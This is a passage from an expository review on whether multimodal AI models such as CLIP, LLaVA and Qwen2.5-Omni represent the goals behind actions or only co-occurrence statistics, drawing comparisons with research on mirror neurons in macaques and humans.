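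The first test used 200,000 synthetic images, each combining an object from ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, with something else that appears with it often, rarely or never in the captions. A language model wrote a scene for each pair, such as a blueberry muffin on a marksman's rifle, and an image generator drew it. CLIP had to name the ImageNet object. Its accuracy correlated with the pair's PMI at 0.97, and was 14 percentage points higher for the top 5 percent of PMI values than for the bottom 5 percent. CLIP gets any single image either right or wrong, so a correlation as high as 0.97 can only describe averages over groups of images. The 14-point difference is a better guide to the size of the effect.

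PMI corrects for how common each word is, so the gap isn't just due to rare objects being hard to recognise. But the image generator also learned from existing images and may draw unusual combinations badly, which would lower CLIP's accuracy on them. Qu and Xie's second test is less exposed to this problem because it used real ImageNet photographs. They pasted a small picture of another object onto each one, covering at most a tenth of it. The correlation fell to 0.75 and the gap to 10 points. A small added picture can therefore make CLIP worse at recognising the main object, depending on how often the two objects appear together in captions.

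A larger model helped only slightly. Across four sizes of CLIP, the gap on synthetic images shrank from 14.8 points for the smallest to 13.4 for the largest. Further training on photographs with pasted objects reduced the gap on new photographs of that kind from 10 points to 1, but barely changed the gap on synthetic images.

A second study from the same year is more favourable to CLIP. In *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) compared two standard collections of captioned photographs with the training data of each CLIP model they tested. They looked for combinations of objects that did not appear together in the training data, although each object appeared separately. A model succeeded if its ten best matches for a caption included the right photograph, or its ten best matches for a photograph included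 the right caption.

When searching for photographs, the models did about as well on new combinations of objects as on familiar ones. When searching for captions, they did somewhat worse on the new ones, though still well. Wiedemer and colleagues could predict success from the geometric mean of the objects' separate frequencies. For two objects, this is the square root of the product of their frequencies, so one rare object lowers it sharply. All the statistical fits were significant at p < 0.01, and the pattern held across architectures and training sets. The researchers conclude that CLIP learns each object independently and can recombine them, even though objects cluster in the training data.

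Both studies find that counts from the training data predict what CLIP gets right, but they differ on whether the combination matters once the model knows each object. Part of the difference probably comes from the tasks. When CLIP has to name one object in a cluttered scene, the other object can easily interfere. A caption that names both objects gives the model two things to look for, and allowing ten guesses makes the task easier still. Wiedemer and colleagues also count a combination as new if its objects never all appeared together, so the model may have seen every pair in a new combination of three. The 14-point gap is also small enough to suggest that CLIP can handle unusual combinations, though less reliably than common ones.

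If Wiedemer and colleagues' finding extends to actions, a model that has seen walnuts in kitchens and tool tests in factories might well match a new clip to "testing a nutcracker on a walnut". That match would count against the simplest co-occurrence reading, in which walnuts always mean food. It wouldn't show that the model represents the worker's purpose, because the bench and the walnut are both visible and the model could combine the two objects.

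Neither study tests this directly. Wiedemer and colleagues restricted themselves to tangible objects because actions are harder to label in images. Qu and Xie kept only nouns and adjectives for the added objects, and used a language model to remove words that are hard to picture. Their instructions gave the model "browsing" as an example of a word to reject, because a still image can't show an action directly.

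### Who did what to what

An intention belongs to someone. If a woman cracks a nut for a child to eat, a unit for her intention has to connect the cracking with her and the eating with the child. CLIP is bad at much simpler connections. Given a picture of an orange square and a blue triangle, it often scores the caption "a blue square and an orange triangle" higher than the correct one. Researchers call this behaving like a bag of words, because the model seems to treat the picture and the caption as unordered collections of items.

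In *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but Not Uni-modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) confirmed this on three sets of synthetic scenes. CLIP chose the correct caption over one with the attributes swapped 50 to 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

Probes trained separately on each encoder tested whether information about which colour belongs to which object was missing from CLIP's vectors, or whether CLIP failed to use it when comparing them. A probe for "cube", for example, had to read the cube's colour from the vector for a picture or caption that also contained another object. No combination of object and colour appeared in both the training and the test data, so the probes couldn't rely on memorised pairings. The probes were right 95 to 99 percent of the time for images and 99 to 100 percent for text, compared with 12 or 25 percent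 for guessing.

As a check, Koishigarina and colleagues trained encoders to record which attributes were present without linking them to objects. Probes on these encoders reached 66 percent for images and 85 percent for text. Because the text probe scored so high without training on the link, the near-perfect score for CLIP's text encoder is weaker evidence than it seems. The evidence for images is stronger, and a second experiment supports it. A classifier on CLIP's image vectors had to detect a single red sphere among green spheres and red cubes. A list of the colours and shapes present would be the same with or without the red sphere, but the classifier was right more than 80 percent of the time with up to 35 objects in the picture.

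Each encoder therefore encodes which colour goes with which object, but the two do so in ways that don't match. Koishigarina and colleagues largely fixed this mismatch without changing the encoders by multiplying the text vectors by a single matrix trained on captions with swapped attributes. Accuracy at choosing the right caption rose to 94 to 97 percent. On a test of relations between objects in real photographs, a similar matrix raised the score from 0.63 to 0.82.

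They attribute the mismatch to CLIP's training, which does not reward matching the links across modalities. The other captions in a training batch usually describe quite different things, so a list of items is enough to pick the right one. The mismatch also shows that CLIP falls short of the theoretical optimum. An image of an orange square and a blue triangle almost never appears with the swapped caption, so the PMI of that pair is very low, and an optimal model would give it a low score. In practice, CLIP learns something closer to the coarse counts in the first two rows of the table.

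If researchers find the nut unit by comparing CLIP's image and text vectors, it probably reflects that a woman, a child, a nut and eating are all present, and it may be just as active if the child cracks the nut for the woman. A unit inside the image encoder could in principle distinguish the two scenes. However, the probes read colours and similar attributes of objects, and telling who is acting on whom is harder than telling which of two shapes is orange.

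### The case for recovering goals from co-occurrence

Learning from co-occurrence may lead a model to represent goals. Nuts, cracking and words about eating appear together because people crack nuts to eat them. The aim of eating explains why someone picks up the nutcracker, squeezes it, picks out the kernel and puts it in their mouth, and why the caption mentions food. A model that represented this aim could predict all of these things from one variable, without storing a separate association for every pair. A large enough dataset also includes failed attempts, tool tests and people who crack nuts for someone else. A model that tracks aims could predict these clips correctly where the usual associations fail, so it should make better predictions overall.

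In their Platonic Representation Hypothesis, Huh and colleagues propose that neural networks with different training data, objectives and modalities are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They picture the world as a series of events, Z, which produce images, X, and text, Y. A model trained on either images or text learns about Z because Z produces the patterns in its data.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect models to converge on similar representations. A model that has to do many tasks has fewer workable representations to choose from. A larger model is more likely to find the best one. Neural networks also tend towards simple solutions, which should favour representing one common cause over many separate associations.

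The mathematical argument comes from Huh and colleagues, who consider a model that learns which observations occur close together in time. If each event produces exactly one observation in each modality, and different events always produce different observations, then two observations occur together exactly as often as the events that produced them. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is therefore the same between two events, between their images and between their texts. Contrastive models of images and of text should then learn the same similarities, which also hold between the events.

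Huh and colleagues also have evidence from real models. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks represented images more similarly to one another. Language models that predicted text better represented captions more similarly to how vision models represent the corresponding pictures.

One study measured how often pairs of colours occur within four pixels of each other in small photographs, then used the pointwise mutual information of each pair to arrange the colours in space. The result roughly matched the arrangement that people perceive, and so did arrangements from two language models trained only on text. Co-occurrence was enough to recover much of the structure of human colour perception, even though that structure was not part of the training signal. Someone could reasonably ask why the same should not hold for goals.

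### Where the argument runs into trouble

The main difficulty is the assumption that different events always produce different observations. Ten seconds of a woman cracking a walnut can look and sound the same whether she wants to eat it or to demonstrate the nutcracker. If four in five such clips show someone who wants to eat, the best possible model would assign that goal a probability of 0.8, and no amount of training on such clips would improve that estimate for any particular woman. Colour is easier because neighbouring pixels show colours directly.

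Huh and colleagues acknowledge that their proof strictly holds only when observations preserve all the information about events. Their example is a belief in freedom of speech, which is easy to write and hard to photograph. They suggest that when modalities carry different information, models can agree only as far as the shared information allows. In one experiment, longer and more detailed captions brought language models closer to vision models. By the same logic, longer videos and captions that mention purposes should help models encode intentions. If the clip continues until the woman puts the kernel in her mouth, her purpose is much less ambiguous.

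Captions, though, may record only a guess about someone's purpose. The person who writes "cracking a walnut to eat it" has often seen only the picture the model is given, and may have guessed the purpose from the nutcracker and the table. A model that learned such captions perfectly would reproduce the captioner's guesses, including any wrong ones about the factory worker.

It's also unclear whether goals are among the events that the model would recover. Huh and colleagues summarise the rule these learners follow as "find an embedding in which similarity equals PMI". The resulting similarities are based on how often events occur together and don't specify what caused what. The counts in the example would be the same whether wanting to eat led people to crack nuts or cracking nuts out of habit led them to eat. A model might need to represent goals to predict the data well, but the proof doesn't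 establish that it does.

Rare cases also have little influence on training. A model that ignores the bench in the example favours the wrong word on only four clips in 1,000, and it can reduce its loss more by learning something about the other 996. The bag-of-words results show this happening in real models. CLIP's encoders contain the information needed to reject a swapped caption, but CLIP doesn't use it because its training seldom requires it.

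Finally, the convergence so far is limited. Huh and colleagues compared how a vision model and a language model group 1,024 images and their captions. For each item, they counted how many of its ten nearest neighbours were the same in both models. The best score was 0.16 out of 1, so the models shared fewer than two neighbours in ten on average. That is well above the roughly one in a hundred expected by chance, but most of each model's structure still differs from the other's. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the mismatch is noise or a sign of important differences.

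A unit that learned only from co-occurrence could still represent goals, so how it learned doesn't settle what it encodes. This would require that goals leave enough traces in the data and that representing them helps the model with its training task. Neither condition is likely to hold for short clips of familiar actions.

### Models that generate text

CLIP only scores image-text pairs, whereas LLaVA and other generative models produce an answer word by word. Their training minimises −ln p(word | image, earlier words), so the best possible model predicts the conditional probability of each word, not its PMI. The two are closely related, because ln p(y | x) is the PMI of x and y plus ln p(y), which favours common words.

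In the example, 60 percent of nut-cracking clips have "eating" in the caption and 8 percent have "testing". A generative model that used only the nut-cracking would give "eating" more than seven times the probability of "testing", while the PMI scores correspond to a ratio of less than two to one. Generative training could make the wrong answer about the factory worker more likely, unless the model also uses the bench.

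Qu and Xie found that the influence of co-occurrence carries over to the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5. They trained a copy with a CLIP encoder trained on LAION-400M and asked it questions about photographs. For each question, they averaged the PMI of all pairs of words in the question and the correct answer, such as "wear", "glasses" and "woman". The model's accuracy correlated with this average both on questions about text in images (0.70) and on general open-ended questions (0.62). In both cases, it was 15 percentage points more accurate at the top of the PMI range than at the bottom. The standard LLaVA, which uses OpenAI's original CLIP encoder, showed nearly the same pattern.

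Qu and Xie attribute this to CLIP's encoder. But LLaVA's language model may also contribute to the effect, because it has learned from large amounts of web text in which the same words tend to occur together.

LLaVA was also more likely to answer "yes" when the words in a question often occur together, with a correlation of 0.77 for questions whose correct answer was "yes". If this also holds when the correct answer is "no", asking a model "Is she cracking the nut to eat it?" is a poor test of whether it has recognised her intention, because "nut", "crack" and "eat" probably occur together often, whatever she is doing.

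The bag-of-words result applies less directly to LLaVA, because it concerns comparing two finished vectors, which LLaVA doesn't do. Even so, Koishigarina and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which LLaVA-1.5 did poorly at finding an object defined by a combination of colour and shape, a task that a simple classifier could do from CLIP's image vectors. It seems that the encoder captures the information but LLaVA doesn't use it well.

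The limit that Stuart and Wolf proved for three modalities shouldn't apply to a generative model that processes video, sound and words in one sequence, because such a model can do more than add up pairwise scores. It could learn that a cracking sound means success with a walnut and failure with a steel ball, but it would still need enough clips with unusual pairings of sound and picture.

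## What did neuroscience learn from asking this about mirror neurons?

Researchers first found mirror neurons in macaque monkeys, in an area towards the front of the brain called F5, which helps plan hand and mouth movements. A typical one fires both when the monkey grasps a piece of food and when it sees an experimenter do the same. Many neuroscientists concluded that these cells let the monkey understand what the experimenter is trying to do. Others think the cells only link sights and movements that the monkey has often experienced together.

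Each of the main experiments kept one part of an action the same and changed another. Each also had a confound, something else in the experiment that could explain the result.

### Sounds and hidden endings

Some neurons in F5 closely resemble the hypothetical nut unit. In *Hearing Sounds, Understanding Actions* (2002), Kohler, Keysers and colleagues recorded 497 neurons in three macaques and found 63 that fired both when the monkey performed a hand action and when it heard the sound of that action. More of these neurons responded most strongly to a breaking peanut than to any other sound. Only five of 32 neurons responded to loud noises and animal calls, and they did so weakly.

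In a further test, the team recorded 33 neurons, using two actions for each, such as breaking a peanut and ripping paper. The monkey saw and heard each action, only saw it, only heard it, or performed it. In 22 of the neurons, the action that produced the stronger response by sight also did so by sound.

One of these neurons responded most strongly when the monkey saw and heard a peanut break, less strongly to the sound alone, and not at all to the sight alone. Kohler and colleagues point out that the crack signals success. The neuron might therefore represent the goal of opening the peanut, but a neuron that fires only when there is a cracking sound would respond the same way.

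The experiment is confounded because the sight and sound of an action normally occur together, as Kohler and colleagues acknowledge. A monkey that breaks a peanut sees its own hands and hears the crack at almost the same moment. The experiment had no condition that combined the sight of one action with the sound of another, and none in which a peanut broke by accident. Breaking and tearing are also by far the most frequent noisy actions that monkeys perform, and 48 of the 63 neurons responded best to peanut breaking or paper ripping. We would expect this if the neurons encoded only co-occurrence, although a brain that represents goals might also have more neurons for common ones.

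A year earlier, Umiltà and colleagues had shown monkeys the beginning of a grasp and hidden the end behind a screen. About half of the mirror neurons still fired, although the monkeys could only guess that the hand had closed on the object. Press, Heyes and Kilner (2010) conclude in *Learning to understand others' actions* that something besides the visible part of an action must help drive these neurons.

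The result shows that the neurons don't need to see the fingers close, but they could still have learned what usually comes next, because a hand that reaches for an object nearly always grasps it. The start of the movement may also indicate how it will end. *Dynamic population coding of kinematic structure across executed and observed actions* (Chatzimichail, Paschalidis and colleagues, 2026) found in neural recordings that the hand's movement during 200 milliseconds early in a reach was enough to predict activity that still distinguished between grips.

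Early reports also suggested that mirror neurons don't respond to hand movements without an object, which seemed to support the view that they encode goals rather than kinematics. According to Chatzimichail and colleagues, later studies found that most mirror neurons do respond to such movements, but more weakly.

### The same grasp for different purposes

Breaking a peanut and closing a hand on food are immediate goals. In 2005, Fogassi and colleagues tested whether mirror neurons also encode the further purpose of an action. They recorded from the inferior parietal lobule, an area further back in the brain that also contains mirror neurons, while monkeys watched an experimenter reach for an object, grasp it, and either put it in the mouth or place it in a container.

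The review *What We Know Currently about Mirror Neurons* estimates that 41 of the 165 neurons in this study were mirror neurons. Averaged over this study and a similar one, 53 percent of mirror neurons fired more when the experimenter ate the object, 17 percent fired more when the experimenter placed it, and 30 percent showed no difference. Most of the mirror neurons therefore seemed to be sensitive to the action's further purpose, which Rozzi and Coudé (2015) call an overarching goal in *Grasping actions and social interaction*.

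But the container was a cue for placing. A neuron could respond differently in the two conditions because it associated containers with what usually happens near them, without representing what the experimenter wanted. Keeping a container in view in both conditions would remove this cue, but the hand might still move differently. Chatzimichail and colleagues cite experiments showing that people often move differently when they grasp the same object for different purposes. In recordings they cite from the ventral premotor cortex, which includes F5, 70.9 percent of neurons were selective for grip type and only 12.8 percent responded exclusively to the goal. The monkeys may also have found eating more interesting than placing, which would help explain why so many more neurons responded most strongly to eating.

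In *Grasping the Intentions of Others with One's Own Mirror Neuron System* (2005), Iacoboni, Molnar-Szakacs and colleagues asked a similar question about people. They scanned the brains of 23 volunteers who watched a hand grasp a cup. In one scene, the table was set for tea, which suggested the person wanted to drink. In the other, tea was over, which suggested the person wanted to clean up. Other clips showed the two scenes without a hand, or the hand and cup on an empty background. The hand grasped the cup by the handle and by the body equally often in both scenes, so the type of grip couldn't explain a difference in brain activity between them.

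One region on the right side of the frontal cortex was more active when volunteers saw a grasp in a scene than when they saw a grasp alone or a scene alone. It also responded more to the drinking clips than to the cleaning clips (p < 0.003), but did not differ reliably between the two scenes when no hand was shown (p > 0.19), so the effect seems to depend on the combination of grasp and scene. The region's activity did not differ between the eleven volunteers who simply watched the clips and the twelve who were asked to work out the intention.

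Familiarity remains a confound. Iacoboni and colleagues acknowledge that drinking is more common and more practised than cleaning up, and a region that responds more to familiar sequences would show the same difference. Each scene was also paired with only one purpose, so participants never saw someone clear away a cup from a table set for tea. A brain scan also averages over many neurons, so it can't show that any of them was a mirror neuron.

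Iacoboni and colleagues' explanation is close to the co-occurrence reading. They propose that seeing a grasp also activates neurons for "the motor acts that are most likely to follow the observed one" in that setting. *Neuronal Chains for Actions in the Parietal Lobe* develops a related idea into a computational model of the neurons that Fogassi's team recorded. Such a chain of neurons could predict that a hand at a tea table will bring the cup to the mouth because that usually happens. Iacoboni and colleagues count this as recognising an intention, because they define ascribing an intention as inferring the next goal. Their definition requires less than representing the grasp as a means to drinking.

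### The same goal with the opposite movement

Umiltà and colleagues (2008) trained two macaques to grasp things with two kinds of pliers in order to separate a goal from the movement that achieves it. Normal pliers close when the hand closes, but reverse pliers close when the hand opens, so the monkey has to make the opposite movement to achieve the same goal.

*Mirror neuron activity is no proof for action understanding* reports that activity in F5 did not differ between the two kinds of pliers. *Extending the Reach of Tooling Theory* describes two groups of neurons in the primary motor cortex, which controls the muscles more directly than F5 does. One group followed the closing of the pliers, whichever way the hand moved, and the other followed the movement of the hand.

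This is the best evidence in the series against the idea that neurons track only how the hand moves. However, the tips of the pliers closed on the object in both cases, so a neuron that tracked the tips would give the same result as one that represented the goal of grasping. The neurons were active while the monkey itself was using the pliers, so they may represent the monkey's own goal, but this doesn't show that they represent anyone else's. The experiment also didn't vary what the monkey wanted the object for.

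### Did association build mirror neurons?

Monkeys can't have evolved neurons specifically for pliers or ripping paper, so at least some mirror neuron responses must depend on experience. *The ontogenetic origins of mirror neurons* (Cook, 2012) uses tool-use and audiovisual mirror neurons as evidence about how mirror neurons develop.

Heyes's associative sequence learning model gives a general explanation of how mirror neurons form. At first, neurons that respond to the sight of an action are only weakly and unsystematically connected to neurons that produce actions. When a monkey grasps something, it usually sees its own hand grasping, so the two kinds of neuron are active together. Their connection strengthens if they are active close together in time and if activity in one makes activity in the other more likely. The second condition resembles high pointwise mutual information between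 the two. Eventually, the sight of a grasp is enough to activate the neuron for grasping, making it a mirror neuron.

If this is right, unusual experience should produce unusual mirror responses. Catmur and colleagues tested this in 2007 by training people to move their index finger when they saw a little finger move, and their little finger when they saw an index finger move. Afterwards, watching a little finger move activated the part of the motor cortex that controls the index finger. A second experiment trained people to lift a hand when they saw a foot lift, and a foot when they saw a hand lift. Some areas of the premotor and parietal cortex responded more to the sight of hands in people with ordinary training, but more to the sight of feet in people with this "counter-mirror" training.

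These experiments show that new pairings can change mirror responses in adults. They don't prove that mirror neurons first develop this way, and they measured muscles and brain regions, not individual neurons. Even so, the results would be hard to explain if an action's meaning alone determined which motor neurons respond to it.

In 2009, Hickok used the finger experiment to object to the theory that mirror neurons provide action understanding. If mirror activity were the basis of understanding, people whose mirror responses had been reversed should misunderstand what they see. But Hickok assumed that they did not mistake an index finger for a little finger. Press and colleagues reply that no study had measured whether counter-mirror training changes how well people understand actions.

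Press and colleagues also argue that we can't infer what mirror neurons do from how they develop. Mirror neurons that develop through association could still help the brain infer intentions. They describe how this might work, using the example of someone in the street who raises a hand either to hail a taxi or to swat a wasp. If a taxi is approaching, the observer's brain expects that the person intends to hail it. From this intention it predicts an immediate goal, and from the goal, how the arm will move. It then compares this prediction with the observed movement and uses any error to revise its estimate of the goal and the intention. Mirror neurons would supply the learned knowledge of which goals usually serve an intention and which movements usually serve a goal.

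This is similar to the inverse planning that Baker and colleagues tested with mazes. The account shows that mirror neurons could arise through association and still play a role in understanding, but it doesn't show that they do.

Another objection is that people can understand some actions without mirror activity. *Mirror neuron activity is no proof for action understanding* gives the example of people watching a dog bark, who know what the dog is doing although brain scans show no activity in the parietal and frontal mirror areas. Mirror neurons could still have a role in understanding a grasp, but the example means researchers have to measure understanding separately instead of assuming it wherever mirror neurons fire.

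### Movements and shared codes

More recent studies look at what populations of neurons represent together. Chatzimichail and colleagues recorded 433 neurons in the premotor cortex of two macaques while the monkeys grasped four objects, each requiring a different grip, or watched a person grasp them. Of these neurons, 285 were active in both conditions and 148 only when the monkey acted.

A classifier could determine from the mirror neurons' activity which grip the monkey was watching. Different neurons carried this information at different moments as the hand moved. The team could also predict the neurons' activity from the position and speed of the fingers and wrist, and predict the hand's movement from the neurons' activity. This relationship was about as strong in neurons that were active only when the monkey acted, so information about the hand's movement isn't unique to mirror neurons.

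Most individual neurons responded differently when the monkey acted and when it watched. Only 67 of the 240 mirror neurons analysed had a consistent ranking of responses to the four grips across the two conditions. Activity across the population matched somewhat better. The ten main patterns of activity during watching accounted for 67.2 percent of the variation in activity while the monkey watched and 26.7 percent while it acted. A classifier trained on one condition could also identify the grip in the other from the middle of the movement onwards.

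Zhao and Schieber (2025), in *Progressively shifting patterns of co-modulation among premotor cortex neurons*, found even less overlap. Their three macaques reached for, grasped and manipulated four objects, then watched a person do the same. The analysis left out activity common to all four objects. This may help explain the difference, because Zhao and Schieber note that studies that keep this activity find more similarity. In two monkeys, the patterns that distinguished the objects were almost entirely different for doing and watching, but the third showed some overlap.

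However, the patterns were related to one another in partly the same way when the monkey acted and when it watched. In one session, for example, the pattern for the sphere was closest to the pattern for one of the cylinders and farthest from the pattern for the button in both cases. Zhao and Schieber found such similarities using canonical correlation analysis, which finds the directions along which two sets of data are most strongly correlated. Once the hand had begun to hold the object, the strongest correlation between doing and watching averaged 0.73, compared with 0.88 between two samples of the monkey's own actions.

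A search for single units can miss a match of this kind, as with the separate image and text directions that Lee and colleagues found in CLIP-type models. But finding the match doesn't show what the two sides have in common. In both monkey studies, each object came with its own way of handling it, so the shared structure could concern the object, the grip or the immediate goal.

Neither team varied the purpose of the grasp. The recordings are strong evidence that premotor neurons carry information about kinematics, which could explain some earlier results that seemed to show neurons encoding goals. The neurons may carry other information too, and Chatzimichail and colleagues think that information about grips and goals often coexists. Zhao and Schieber also suggest that a monkey watching someone else may be preparing its own response. A neuron might then be active because of what the monkey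 could do next, regardless of what the other person wants.

### Switching neurons off in a simulation

None of these experiments shows what mirror neurons contribute, because researchers can't yet switch off only the mirror neurons in a monkey's brain. Mirror neurons lie among other neurons and belong to several cell types. *Selective perturbation of mirror and non-mirror neurons in an in silico model* (Guglielmi, Albertini and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a simulation with 355 units, one for each neuron in earlier recordings from three monkeys. The neurons came from F5 and two connected areas, AIP in the parietal cortex and F6 in the premotor cortex. During the recordings, the monkeys either grasped one of three objects or held still, depending on a sound, and also watched an experimenter do the same task.

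In the simulation, the input to each neuron changes according to

τᵢ dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ φ(xⱼ) + I.

Here xᵢ is the total input to neuron i, and φ converts this input into a firing rate between 0 and 1. The weight wᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i, I is the input from outside the network, and τᵢ determines how quickly the effect of past input fades. Training adjusted the connections until the simulated neurons fired like the recorded ones. Across 20 networks with different starting weights, the average correlation between simulated and recorded activity was 0.943.

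The researchers silenced chosen units by setting their firing rates to zero, then tested how well a classifier could tell from the network's activity whether a trial included a grasp. They compared mirror and non-mirror neurons that were excitatory, meaning that they increase the activity of other neurons. In F5 and F6, silencing the non-mirror neurons impaired classification of the monkey's own actions more than silencing the mirror neurons did. In AIP, silencing the mirror neurons impaired classification of the experimenter's actions more. This fits the idea that mirror neurons in AIP help represent what others do, but the classifier only had to detect whether someone grasped the object, not why.

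Silencing inhibitory neurons, which dampen the activity of other neurons, had a much larger effect, whether or not they were mirror neurons. In F5 and F6, silencing them also made it harder to tell who was acting. Inhibitory neurons help keep a network's activity stable, so removing them can disturb many kinds of information at once, which is another reason for caution about ablation results.

In the simulation, a classifier trained to identify the object from acting performed at chance when tested on watching, and vice versa. Chatzimichail's team found better transfer in their recordings, but those came from different areas, tasks and neurons. The simulation also used separate input connections for acting and watching, so part of the difference between the two was built in.

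Guglielmi and colleagues caution that many sets of connections can reproduce the same activity, so those in their networks should not be taken as the brain's actual connections. The simulation also has no behaviour of its own. Silencing its units changes what a classifier can decode from the network, but can't show whether silencing a monkey's neurons would make it understand less.

### What carries over to AI models

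The most useful design for testing the nut unit is the one Fogassi's team used, with better control of the container and the movement. Researchers could show a model identical video frames of a woman cracking a walnut, preceded by different scenes that make her purpose clear. Her movements would be the same in both versions, which no experimenter can guarantee with a live hand. Food and testing equipment should be visible in both, so that neither reveals her purpose. The clip should end before she eats the nut or throws it away, so that the unit can't respond to the outcome.

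Researchers could also adapt the pliers experiment by showing a model clips of a person opening a walnut with normal and reverse pliers. A unit that encodes the goal of opening the walnut should respond to both. They would also need clips in which the tips close in the same way without opening anything, to rule out a unit that follows the tips. Cutting a video short is an easy way to hide the ending, but it leaves the same problem as in monkeys. The comparison between doing and watching has no direct counterpart in CLIP or LLaVA, which don't act, but it could apply to models that control robots. Some researchers have deliberately built networks with a mirror-like alignment.

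Researchers can also check what a model learned from if its training data is public. They can count how often nut-cracking appears with words about eating, as Qu and Xie did for pairs of objects in LAION-400M, whereas nobody can count every time a monkey has heard a peanut crack. Researchers could then test the nut unit on combinations that are rare or absent in the data. This is mostly possible with open models, because many companies don't publish their training data.

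Researchers could also change the training itself, in a version of Catmur's experiment. They could train two copies of a model on the same clips of nut-cracking, using captions that give the usual purposes for one copy and swap them for the other. If the unit's responses changed but the model still judged purposes correctly in other tests, the model probably wouldn't rely on that unit for those judgements. If the responses and the judgements changed together, it would be more likely that the model relies on the unit, though further training alters many other units too. Press and colleagues found that this comparison between mirror responses and understanding was missing from research on people.

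Steering and ablation can then test whether that unit is responsible, because they leave the model's weights and input unchanged. They act directly on the AI model being studied, whereas Guglielmi's team had to intervene in an approximation of a brain. Silencing other units of similar size and activity for comparison would help show whether silencing that unit specifically affects judgements of purpose or damages the model more generally.

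## Do models connect an action with its sound, or guess the sound from the picture?

The nut unit responds to a silent video of a woman cracking a walnut and to the sound of the crack alone. When a model receives both and its output mentions a crack, it may be using the soundtrack or inferring the crack from the nutcracker in the picture. Ordinary videos can't show which, because their picture and sound match. Researchers therefore make mismatched clips by replacing a video's sound with the sound of something else. The experiments on monkeys that heard peanuts break had no mismatched condition.

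### Replacing the soundtrack

*Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* (Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) mainly tested the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Omni, an open audio-visual language model. The team used 500 clips based on AudioCaps, a collection of YouTube videos with human descriptions of the sounds. Half the clips kept their own sound, and the other half were given the sound of another clip. To find sounds that nobody could infer from the picture, the team converted captions of the pictures and soundtracks into vectors, matched each picture with a dissimilar soundtrack, and kept the 250 least similar pairs. In one pair, the picture shows a black bird on a wire, and the soundtrack is a man talking over running water.

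The model had to "describe what you see and hear". Another language model compared each description with the reference captions and scored how accurately it covered the sounds, deducting points for missing or invented sounds. These scores had a rank correlation of 0.816 with human ratings on a sample of 200 descriptions. Qwen2.5-Omni's average score for audio was about 60 percent on clips whose sound matched the picture and 23 percent on clips whose sound didn't.

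Many of the errors came from what the picture showed. One clip showed a helicopter over a city, with a crying baby and a child's voice on the soundtrack. When asked what it could hear, the model described the sound of the helicopter as "clear and distinct", although it also mentioned a child speaking. A model would make this mistake if it had learned that the sight and sound of a helicopter occur together much more often than chance would predict, and relied on that more than on the soundtrack.

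A good description of an ordinary video is therefore weak evidence that a model used the sound. But the mismatched clips are a crude test for actions, because the new soundtrack differs from the original in almost everything, including timing. A video of someone cracking a nut, with the sound of tearing paper timed to the squeeze of the hand, would test more directly whether the model connects the action with its sound.

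### What remains readable inside the model

A low score could mean that the sound never reaches the language model in a usable form. Selvakumar and colleagues checked this with the logit lens. A language model multiplies its final-layer activation vector h by a matrix W to score every word in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same matrix to the vector hₗ from an earlier layer l, so Whₗ shows which words would score highest if the model stopped at that layer.

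The team did this at each position in the sequence that holds a piece of the soundtrack and kept the highest-scoring word. In the last five layers, these words often named the source of the sound, such as "drill", "engine" or "horse". Some were in Chinese, which makes up a substantial part of the text Qwen's language model was trained on.

By the judge's estimate, the decoded words captured 61.4 percent of the audio content, compared with 23 percent for the written descriptions. The gap was larger in MiniCPM-o 2.6 (75.4 against 22.1 percent) and smaller in VideoLLaMA 2.1 (59.9 against 34.1 percent). The two scores aren't quite comparable, because the first measures only how many of the real sounds appear among the decoded words, whereas a description also loses points for invented sounds. Even so, the team found clips where the description left out a sound that the decoded words included.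 *Omni-Modal LLMs Know More Than They Say* (2026) also finds that models can extract the relevant information from a modality and then fail to use it in their answers. The model reasoned better when it first wrote a description of each modality.

In Qwen2.5-Omni, the logit lens recovered the sources of sounds, such as "horse" and "keyboard", more reliably than actions, such as "neighing" and "typing". This may be partly due to the method, which keeps only the top word at each position and so misses an action ranked second. But if the pattern is real, the nut unit's response to a crack might represent a nut without representing that anyone is cracking it, let alone why.

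### Blocking sight and sound

Selvakumar and colleagues used attention knockouts to find out how audio and video each affect the description. A knockout sets the attention from chosen positions in the sequence to others to zero, so that no information passes directly between them. The team blocked attention from the words of the description to either the audio or the video, in nine neighbouring layers at a time. They asked for descriptions of the picture and the sound separately. The table gives the approximate effects on Qwen2.5-Omni's scores at the layers where the effect was largest.

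| Description and clips | Audio blocked | Video blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Picture, matched clips | No clear change | 10% worse |
| Sound, matched clips | 10% worse | 10% worse |
| Picture, mismatched clips | No clear change | 40% worse |
| Sound, mismatched clips | 50% worse | 50% better |

On matched clips, blocking the audio lowers the score only slightly, because the model can usually infer the sound from the picture. A model that sees a barking dog can write "barking" without the soundtrack. On mismatched clips, only the soundtrack provides the right sound, and blocking it lowers the score by up to half. Blocking the video in the deep layers removes the misleading visual cue, and the description then follows the soundtrack more closely. The model must already have had usable information about the sound, since blocking the video adds none. VideoLLaMA 2.1 showed a similar recovery, and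 MiniCPM-o 2.6 a weaker one.

Selvakumar and colleagues suspect that the bias towards vision comes from training. They gave Qwen2.5-Omni's partly written descriptions to Qwen2.5-VL, a related model with no audio input, and checked how it ranked the next word. For words about sounds, Qwen2.5-Omni's choice was also Qwen2.5-VL's first choice 66 percent of the time. This figure overstates how often Qwen2.5-Omni ignored the sound, because in half of the clips the sound matched the picture, and a model could often predict the right word from the picture alone.

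The finding about deep layers may also depend on the task. Suharitdamrong, Awais and colleagues (2026), in *From Senses to Decisions*, gave the same 3-billion-parameter model multiple-choice questions about who speaks, what they say and when. Attention to the video rose sharply at layer 31, but it went mostly to a few positions that attract attention in many inputs and carry little information about the scene. When the researchers cut all text off from the video and audio starting at layer 31, accuracy was still about 42 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing. The information had already moved into the words of the question in the middle layers, and from there to the answer.

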